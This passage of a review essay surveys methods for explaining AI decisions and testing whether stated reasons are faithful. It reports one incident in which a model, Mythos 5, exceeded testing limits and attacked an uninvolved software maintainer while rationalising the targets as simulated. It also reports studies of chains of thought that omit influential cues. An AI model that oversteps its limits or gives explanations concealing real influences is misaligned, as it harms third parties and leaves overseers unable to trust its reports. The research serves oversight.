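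Prakken and Ratsma also trained classifiers on the customer and admissions data and explained their predictions. In the admissions data, a precedent forced 95.1% of the correct predictions and 68.8% of the incorrect ones, so the lack of a forcing precedent was a useful warning of error. In the customer data, the figures were 96.9% and 93.5%, so most of the mistakes would also have come with a precedent that the opponent could not distinguish. Conflicts between precedents were a better warning in those data, because the classifier was noticeably less accurate on customers whose precedents conflicted.

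The method assumes that each factor favours the same side whatever the other factors are, so it cannot represent the case of April, the job applicant whose qualifications each helped her but together counted against her. In the tests, a program used each factor's correlation with the outcome to decide which side it favoured. In one explanation of why a customer would stay, the method listed being a man among the factors that could make up for his shorter membership. It did so because of a correlation in the records, and had no evidence that the classifier gave his sex any weight.

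### Learning the rules from behaviour

A program can learn from a system's behaviour which facts support an action and which cancel that support, without starting from a list of which side each factor favours. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) does this with an algorithm called ARIA, short for "argumentative rule induction". The thesis is about AI agents that follow norms with the help of an adviser, as Pinocchio has Jiminy Cricket, and ARIA finds the exceptions to a norm. ARIA can also justify a black-box system's action, given a table of situations labelled by whether the system took that action.

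Every possible fact, such as "high debts", becomes an argument. ARIA adds an argument τ, which stands for the action, and a standing objection λ, which attacks τ. A fact supports the action by attacking λ. For a lender's refusals, ARIA might find this chain of attacks:

guarantor → high debts → λ → τ (refuse)

To justify a decision, ARIA keeps only the facts that are true of the case, along with λ and τ. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. If an applicant has high debts and no guarantor, nothing attacks "high debts", so it is accepted and λ is rejected. That leaves τ accepted, and the high debts justify the refusal. If the applicant also has a guarantor, "guarantor" attacks "high debts", so "high debts" is rejected, λ is accepted, and τ is rejected. The result can serve as a justification only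 if it matches the system's decision.

ARIA finds the attacks by searching. It starts with τ alone, changes one attack at a time, and looks for the graph with the lowest value of

errors + (number of attacks) / (number of arguments)²

The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors ranks higher, and size matters only when graphs have the same number of errors. The basic version can't express a rule such as "refuse if either fact is present but not both". Alcaraz therefore offers one variant with extra arguments for absent facts, and another in which arguments can support as well as attack one another.

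Alcaraz compared the basic version with the support variant on 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. In one scenario, the car can save two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Both versions chose the two. The basic version gave two reasons: the two were crossing legally, and the choice made no difference to the number of children saved. The variant cited only the legal crossing, which nothing in its graph could override. Although both versions were 98.4% accurate on the same test data, a difference in the number of children saved could have changed the decision in the basic version's graph but not in the variant's.

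On six standard data sets, the basic version of ARIA was right 91.5% of the time on average, against 89.5% for a common type of classifier. Without one set of heart-disease records, the classifier would have had the higher average. These figures measure agreement with recorded labels, such as medical diagnoses and flower species, so they show that ARIA can learn a task but do not measure how well it justifies another system's decisions.

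### Supplying the unstated principle

People rarely state every premise of an argument. For example, "We refused you because your income is low" leaves out the premise that people with low incomes are less likely to repay. Such an argument is called an enthymeme. *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals* (Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2022) outlines a dialogue system that can make the unstated premises explicit.

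In their example, the system tells a refused applicant that an income above €2,500 and a more qualified job would have secured the loan. The applicant doubts they can get a better job, so the system replies that an income above €3,000 would be enough in their current one. The applicant can't reach that income either. The system then sets aside an unstated principle it has relied on so far, that nobody can become younger, and mentions that the lender would have accepted someone five years younger. The applicant finds this useful because their partner might qualify.

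Such a system must be able to generate realistic altered applications and run the model on them. Berman and colleagues had not yet built the system. The principles in their example concern what an applicant can change, so rejecting one gets the applicant a different suggestion but does not correct a mistaken belief about how the model treats income.

*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) illustrates that problem with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Sam earns €31,000, and 3 + 1 = 4, so Sam gets the loan. The bank truthfully explains that it based the decision on Sam's income. But Sam will probably conclude that the income was high enough, and someone who is refused a loan with an income of €50,000 will conclude that it was too low. Each assumes a sensible principle that the bank doesn't use.

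Berman shows how to prevent this for generalised linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results:

prediction = *g*⁻¹(β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + …)

Here *g*⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability or another quantity, and a higher sum never gives a lower prediction. Compared with a reference case whose value is *R*, an input *X* contributes β(*X* − *R*). Suppose a model predicts that a patient will be satisfied with back surgery, and the explanation cites the patient's "relatively mild back pain". The reader will infer that the model generally associates milder pain with satisfaction. This must be correct, because the pain is below the reference and its contribution is positive, so β must be negative, and the same β applies to every patient. Berman notes that the inference may be wrong for an opaque model, in which mild pain may raise the predicted chance of satisfaction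 for one patient and lower it for another.

Whether a fact counts for or against a decision also depends on what it is compared with. Pain of 4 out of 10 counts in favour of surgery when compared with the average patient's 6, but against it when compared with an ideal patient's 1. Both explanations are correct, so whoever writes one should state the comparison.

Berman added such explanations to a prototype of a tool that Swedish spine clinics use, with the general principles under a "More information" button. Because the prototype displayed these principles, one of the surgeons who tried it was able to question whether the relation between age and satisfaction was really a curve. Berman checked the data and found a slight curve that peaked at about 35.

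The thesis also shows a weakness in using correlations to decide which side a factor favours, as Prakken and Ratsma did in their tests. If two inputs are closely related, such as the severity and the duration of pain, a linear model may give one of them a weight with the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. A dialogue built on the correlations would then present, as a reason for the decision, a factor that the model weighted against it. The classifier in the customer test was a type of generalised linear model, so its weights could have shown whether this happened.

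### Computing the exact reasons

In *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2022) start from the model's complete input-output behaviour. Darwiche and other researchers had earlier found ways to compile some classifiers, including random forests and certain neural networks, into a logical formula or circuit that gives the same decision as the classifier for every possible input, even inputs that nobody has recorded.

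One of their examples is a classifier for college admissions:

admit = *E* ∧ (¬*F* ∨ *G* ∨ *W*)

The applicant must have passed the entrance exam (*E*), and must also have applied before (¬*F*), have good grades (*G*) or have work experience (*W*). A "sufficient reason" is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which nothing can be removed. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades. The classifier admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Joining all the sufficient reasons with "or" gives the "complete reason", which for Greg is

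*E* ∧ (¬*F* ∨ *W*)

Susan also passed the exam, but she is a first-time applicant with good grades and no work experience. Her only sufficient reason is the combination of passing the exam and having good grades, so the classifier admits Greg and Susan for different reasons.

A second classifier also accepts a rich hometown (*R*) in place of good grades. Susan comes from a rich town, but her grades would get her in anyway, so the decision about her doesn't depend on her hometown. Even so, passing the exam and coming from a rich town together are now one of her sufficient reasons, which reveals that the classifier is biased. A first-time applicant who passed the exam but has poor grades and no work experience will get in only if they come from a rich town. Nobody had to suspect the hometown beforehand to find this bias, as they would in a test that alters one factor at a time.

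If the circuit has a suitable form, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But the list of sufficient reasons can be very long, and the inputs have to be meaningful to the reader. The formula also leaves out how the original classifier reaches its decision, for example by calculating probabilities and comparing them with a threshold. The reasons show exactly which inputs settle the decision but, like any list of inputs, they contain no goal.

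*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) applies similar logic to reasoning from precedents, by representing the reasoner itself as a classifier. It can then explain why a set of cases supports one outcome over another. A lender's model trained on the same cases may still have other reasons, because the methods differ greatly in what they know about the model:

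| Method | What it knows | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prakken and Ratsma | Training cases, the side each factor favours, the output to explain | Whether a precedent forces the output, or what one must assume |
| ARIA | A record of situations and actions | That a set of rules gives the same output |
| Berman and colleagues | The model's outputs for altered applications | Which changes would reverse the decision |
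| Berman | The weights of a linear model | That the principle a reader infers is the model's own |
| Darwiche and Hirth | The full input-output function | Which facts guarantee the decision |

Two models could refuse Carla for different reasons. The first refuses people with high debts who have also missed a payment or have no guarantor. The second ignores debts and refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has no guarantor. Both refuse Anna, approve Ben and refuse Carla, so the dialogue about precedents is identical for both. The exact method attributes Carla's refusal to her debts together with her missed payment in the first model, and to the missed payment alone in the second. If Carla pays off her debts and applies again, the first model will approve her and the second will still refuse her.

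## Writing the reasons out in words, and how readers take them

A logical formula for a decision means little to most applicants, so someone has to put the reasons into ordinary sentences. Programs can do this too, but some learn only what a person would probably say in the same situation, without looking for the system's own reasons.

### Learning from people who think aloud

The work on "AI rationalization" began this way. Ehsan and colleagues asked 12 people to explain their moves aloud while playing *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. This produced 225 pairs of a move and a remark. To have a known right answer for every situation, the researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences according to what is happening in the game. They then trained a network to translate a triple

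(*s*₁, *a*, *s*₂)

into such a sentence. Here *s*₁ is the layout of the board and the frog's position before the move, *a* is the move, and *s*₂ is the layout and position afterwards. As in machine translation, one half of the network compresses the triple into a list of numbers, and the other half turns those numbers into words, one at a time.

In new situations, the network generated the right kind of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common kind. This accuracy measures how well the sentence fits the situation. The triple contains nothing about how the program chose its move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence.

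The researchers also asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food. The participants watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave generated rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values. When participants ranked the robots for satisfaction, the one that gave rationales came first most often and the one that displayed numbers came last most often, although the numbers were probably closest to the program's actual calculation. One participant wrote of the robot that gave rationales that "he felt like a friend rather than a robot".

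Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the synthetic sentences with players' own explanations. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after each move, switched on the player's microphone and transcribed the explanation, which the player could then correct. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The researchers trained one version of the network on the 7-by-7 area around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first version generated an explanation about cars to the left and in front, while the second generated one about a central position leaving more time to react to cars from either side.

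As in their earlier paper, the researchers concede that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent" but expect some insight from them. Their first user study could not test that expectation, because the moves it showed came from human players and there was no program for the network to explain. In the study, 128 people watched videos of five moves, each with a generated rationale, a remark the researchers had picked as the best from a human player, and a random remark from the collection. They rated, among other things, how well each one helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The generated rationales did much better than the random remarks and worse than the best human ones, which is evidence that the generated rationales were plausible.

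In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions of the network:

| Question | Preferred the whole-board rationales | Preferred the 7-by-7 rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 48 | 15 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 46 | 17 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 45 | 18 |

Participants often said that the agent with the whole-board rationales was thinking ahead. Both kinds of rationale accompanied the same moves, so the agents differed in apparent foresight only because of the text. Ehsan and colleagues note that a program can learn to play well while seeing only a small part of the board. The more popular whole-board rationales could then mention logs that the program had no information about. Some participants wanted the detailed version after a mistake so that they could find and fix the faulty step, which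 would work only if the rationale described steps the program had taken.

### Rationales on demand

A language model can write a rationale for almost any output, including one it did not choose, without needing a collection of remarks about each task. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) recorded how often agents gave reasons for outputs they had not chosen in experiments on groups of AI agents. The agents were copies of a small language model acting as security analysts, and each had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. Each agent generated its choice first, then a one-sentence reason.

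The researchers did not simply take the choice from the text. They read off the probability *P* that the model gave to dismissal, sharpened it slightly, and drew the action at random with the resulting probability:

P(dismiss) = σ(ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) / 0.7)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the result back into a probability. If *P* is 0.6, the formula gives 0.64, so an agent whose text argues for dismissal will still escalate the alert 36% of the time. When the action drawn contradicted the text, the researchers discarded the reason. If other agents were meant to see the reason, the researchers tried to have the model write a new one for the action drawn.

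| | Other agents could see reasons | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Reason contradicted the action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a new reason | 11.0% | 0% |
| Reason left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

About one in eight of the reasons other agents could read were therefore replacements. In these cases, the model's original text had supported one action, but a random draw had selected the opposite one. Magistrali and Shani call the replacements post hoc justifications and warn that a generated rationale is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

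These rates come from an unusual procedure. In ordinary use, a model that gives its answer first can fit the reason to it, so the two seldom conflict. But a random draw usually selects that answer too. A model that assigns two answers almost equal probability can write a confident reason for whichever one is drawn, and the reader will not learn that the other was almost as likely.

### What readers add

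Readers also contribute to the misunderstanding by inferring human-like beliefs and goals from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish these from the causes of the output. If a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, a user may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

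Even a faithful explanation can mislead in this way. Some systems that classify texts have two components. A selector *m*ₛ picks out words from the text *x*, and a predictor *m*ₚ sees only those words:

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

The symbol ⊙ means that the system blanks out every word the selector did not pick. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor saw only those words. A reader will naturally assume that the system reached its decision by considering what they mean.

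Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer found it interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector might base its verdict on the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", because people tend to highlight words like that. The reader wouldn't know that "Iran" had mattered. A selector could also encode its verdict in the positions of the words it picks. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. In one test with film reviews, it predicted the system's verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the information in the positions.

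Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, draw on psychology to list what people look for in an explanation of behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall:

- **How the car represented the situation:** it registered a speed limit of 50 km/h.
- **What caused that representation:** the sign said 20, but debris covered the camera.
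- **Causes outside the car's representation:** a bump threw the car off the road.
- **The alternative for comparison:** with a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, readers tend to fill it in, often by imagining what they would have thought in the same position. A written rationale usually covers only the first part. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore and the rationale is "because it has whiskers". Readers will assume the classifier detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. It would then make surprising errors on other pictures with long grass.

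The employee's sentence about high debts leaves out the comparison, so the applicant will probably assume that the lender would have approved the loan if the debts had been lower. The applicant may also credit the model with caution, which nobody has measured. The way a company presents its system can encourage this. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), describing a language model as a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has.

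Jacovi and colleagues recommend stating all the parts and letting readers question the system to test their understanding. They call an explanation successful if the reader's picture of the system never conflicts with its later behaviour, and they consider faithfulness helpful but not necessary for this. This standard makes sense for an engineer who can watch the system make thousands of decisions, but an applicant who sees only one refusal has almost nothing to test their picture against.

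### When the reasons are real

Some programs do have goals and beliefs that an explanation can cite. In a belief-desire-intention agent, programmers write out the goals, the ways to achieve each goal, and the conditions that make each way available. The agent uses these when it acts, so another program can read the reasons for an action from them.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee and fetches its own staff card so that it can use the kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts:

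- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card, which the kitchen requires, was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation needs only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The program finds these by leaving out everything the two options have in common. In 1,000 randomly generated agents, as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts, the contrastive ones stayed about the same length.

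Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

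These explanations therefore gained no clear advantage with readers from giving real reasons, which readers had no way to check. The wording and length of the explanations mattered more. The systems in the study behaved as they should, so the results do not show whether true reasons help people notice when a system is wrong.

### Fluent rationales and wrong answers

Several experiments with language models have mixed right and wrong answers to test whether explanations help people notice errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a fictitious model's responses to them. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted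 itself, but this evidence is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used a task much like the lender's. Their 320 participants read a short table of facts and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

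People who saw a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than people who saw the prediction alone, by about 0.45 standard deviations. Across all four conditions, the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in reliance (a partial eta squared of 0.03) and made no significant difference to accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extreme version seems to have increased it less than the neutral one. A plain, sensible account like the employee's may therefore be enough to persuade people.

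Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, choosing ones that participants could follow but seldom solve. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The last column of the table gives the share of responses in which people agreed that the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

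| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

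Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a difference twice that size. The same argument raised acceptance of right answers by much more. The chain of thought barely changed acceptance of wrong answers. Presenting both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which is promising but could also be chance in a study this small.

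The helpfulness ratings differ far more. People thought they learned most about how the AI reached its answer from a text that a different model wrote after being given the answer. They found DeepSeek R1's own chain of thought the least helpful, although R1 generated it on the way to the answer.

On some tasks, explanations help people catch an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's prediction corrected 27.5% of its wrong answers, while people who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% with the prediction alone and 72.5% with the explanation added.

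The difference may come from the task. A logical reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation, but nobody can work out from a table of facts whether a particular student passed. When people have to check an answer against a document, the relevant passages may be more useful than an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people worked faster with a passage-retrieval tool than with the full document, at about the same quality. They were also fast with a language model's explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and became less accurate.

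People may not check the reasoning even when they can. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the verdict. Some accepted a chain with a missing step because they thought the step was too obvious to mention.

These experiments tested whether people could spot wrong answers or faulty steps in an argument. Spotting a wrong account of how the model reached its answer is harder, and the same aids may not help. A refused applicant can confirm that their debts are as high as the employee says. This would probably make the explanation more convincing, but it is no evidence that the model used the debts.

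## Testing the reconstructed reasons against the model

To test the stated reasons against the model, someone has to change something and see whether the model responds as those reasons predict. The main tests, from weakest to strongest, differ in what the tester changes:

| What the tester changes | What the tester needs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The cited fact in the input | The ability to rerun the model | The fact affects the output |
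| The input, by planting a cue that sways the answer | The model's reasoning text too | The text admits an influence known to be present |
| A state inside the model | Access to the model's internals | The state helps produce the output as claimed |

### Changing the cited reason

The lender used the simplest test when it reran its model with a different district and lower debts. A language model can propose the altered input itself, and its proposal is then a prediction about its own behaviour. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, checked such predictions. They gave a model *f* an input *x*, asked it to revise *x* so that its output would become *y*′, and then ran the revised input *x*′ through the same model. The revision is valid if

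*f*(*x*′) = *y*′

In one of their examples, a box of sweets weighs 2 pounds. Brownies triple the weight, jelly beans add 2 pounds, and gummy worms double the total, which gives 16 pounds. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama solved this correctly. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model itself answered 26, so it was wrong about both the arithmetic and what its own answer would be.

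The study covered seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran each revised input twice, once in a fresh conversation and once with the original answer and the request for a revision still in the context. The table gives the median share of valid revisions for four of the six datasets.

| Task | Fresh conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan | 84% | 67% |
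| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 53% | 99% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 94% | 86% |
| School mathematics | 4% | 54% |

On the yes-or-no decisions, individual models ranged from 33% to 90%. The fresh conversation is the fairer test because the lender's model receives an applicant's new form without any record of the expected answer. The jump in mathematics from 4% to 54% suggests that models often repeated a target number that was still in the conversation. Anyone who asks a chatbot to confirm its own explanation in the same conversation may be falsely reassured in the same way.

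Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure in which the model first named the parts of the input that had caused its answer, then changed only those. On the yes-or-no decisions, median validity in a fresh conversation fell from 84% to 47%. The edits were about half as large, so some may have been too small to change the decision. Still, for a typical model, changing the passages it had cited as its reasons failed to produce the decision it predicted about half the time.

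A model can also pass the test by changing too much. One model's revised film reviews were valid 99% of the time, but the revisions altered 72% of the text on average. Replacing most of a bad review with praise will flip almost any verdict, so it shows very little about which words mattered. A pass is informative only if the change is small and limited to the cited reason.

A reason can fail the test even when the model responds to it. If high debts and a missed payment would each be enough for a refusal, removing only one does not change the refusal. The tester has to remove both and then restore them one at a time.

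### The replay of a security incident

Researchers have used the same kind of test on a serious case of misbehaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's language model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it attacked an uninvolved software maintainer, although AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

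In its reasoning text, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggests a reconstruction in which the imagined agent wants to complete the exercise and believes the maintainer is a character in it. The agent goes ahead because an attack on a fictional person harms nobody. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the model look much better than the alternatives do.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested a reconstructed reason by changing the information behind the supposed belief. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then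 let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone real.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect on the model's conduct, unlike the evidence that the victim was real, which had no detectable effect.

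These results count heavily against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought the setting was unreal. A defender could reply that the additions changed the model's information but not necessarily its belief, since Mythos 5 often kept stating while it worked that the maintainer was simulated. But a rational agent would not keep a belief through 16 pieces of contrary evidence during the task and then drop it as soon as someone asked about it. To keep the explanation, the defender would have to give up the assumption of rationality that made the reconstruction explanatory.

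The model's justifications support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file does not favour either hypothesis. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were merely careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers interpret the pattern as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable.

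The replay was itself a simulation, and if Mythos 5 recognised this, it could have attacked for exactly the reason under test. The researchers left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the replay because it was too often aware of being in a simulation. For Mythos 5, the best evidence against this possibility is that, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they gave that answer.

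### Planting a cue

In the replay, the researchers had to guess which belief might have driven the model. They can avoid guessing by planting an influence themselves and checking whether the model's chain of thought mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with models that are now obsolete. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always "A". The models then chose "A" for new questions too. Across the study, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues. In one case, a model used the same phrase to justify opposite answers when asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, it explained that this was part of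 football. When the cue favoured "implausible", it explained that the eighteen was probably a yard line from another sport.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their cues included a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If *h* is the answer that the cue favours, the quantity of interest is

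P(text mentions the cue | answer ≠ *h* without the cue, answer = *h* with it)

The condition limits the test to cases where the cue appears to have changed the answer. Some answers would have switched to *h* by chance, so the researchers corrected for how often models switched to answers that the cue did not favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The texts that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

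The problem persists in newer models. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiments, the model seldom mentioned religion even when changing the applicant's religion had flipped the decision. That test did not use an artificial hint, so the low rates are not limited to exam questions with answers hidden in them.

One reply is that leaving out a cue does not make the rest of the text false. Suppose a model finds two answers almost equally good, for reasons that it states accurately, and a user's hint decides between them. If the text omits the hint, it is incomplete, but a reader can still learn from it why both answers were serious candidates. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues drew a related distinction between reasoning text that rationalises an answer and text in which the model carries out the computation. When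 they made the cues harder to exploit, so that a model had to work through several steps, the steps appeared in the text.

The reply is right about the text as a whole, but it helps least with the question people usually ask, which is why the model gave this answer and not the other one. Answering that question requires identifying the fact that made the difference, which in these experiments was the cue. Emmons and colleagues' result also gives little reassurance about loan decisions, since one word in an application can sway a model without several written steps.

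### Cutting the reasoning short

Planted cues can show that a text omits an influence on the answer. Researchers can test whether the steps it does contain matter by deleting or altering them and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models often kept the same answer after such changes, which suggests that the models could have reached it without the written steps.

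When the answer does change, the result is harder to interpret. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Without any reasoning text, the model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short also changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the model's usual way of working, rather than from losing what the deleted sentences said.

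The filler provides a fairer comparison. When the model kept the first half of its real reasoning, its decisions moved back towards those it made with the full text. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content had a modest but reliable influence. They also tried to increase that influence through training, with the reward

*r* = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × *dep*)

where *dep* is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 if it does not. The training did not make the decisions depend more on what the reasoning said. A model could earn the bonus by needing some text, without using its content, so a flawed test of faithfulness became a flawed target for training.

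They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's decision from the numbers inside it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.63 scored by a classifier that saw only the conversation. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. The decision seems to have formed while the model wrote its reasoning, although a probe applied at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written.

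### Looking inside

Some wrong explanations pass every test on inputs and outputs. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the sum. A parallel route computes the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

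The model's account is a pure example of rational reconstruction because it describes a valid procedure that leads to the right result. Changing the two numbers would not reveal that the model adds by a different method, because the school method predicts 95 for this sum and the correct answer to every other sum the model gets right. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to perform it by whatever means gave correct answers.

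Evidence from inside the network also needs a test. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map of the computation showed an internal feature for "Texas" becoming active before the answer "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how the researchers then replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the supposed Texas feature had represented something else, the swap would probably not have produced the capital of California.

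The map came from a second network, trained to imitate the original and designed to have parts that were easier to interpret. Like any surrogate model, it could match the original's outputs but work differently. The swap reduces this risk because the researchers read the result from the original model. But the method takes a lot of human effort for each question, and researchers have looked for methods that require less.

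### Reasons vectors

Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb propose a cheaper method in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. It treats each artificial neuron as a reason for or against various propositions, such as "this review is positive". The tester runs the network on a sample of cases and records how active the neuron is in each one. The list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector:

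**r** = (*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

A high value for a case counts in favour of that case being the actual one. If an observer starts with a probability *b*(*k*) for each case *k*, the neuron changes the probability of a proposition *A* to

*b*′(*A*) = (sum of *e*^*r*ₖ × *b*(*k*) over the cases where *A* is true) / (the same sum over all cases)

The strength of the reason depends on how far this shifts the odds:

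strength = ½ ln(new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*)

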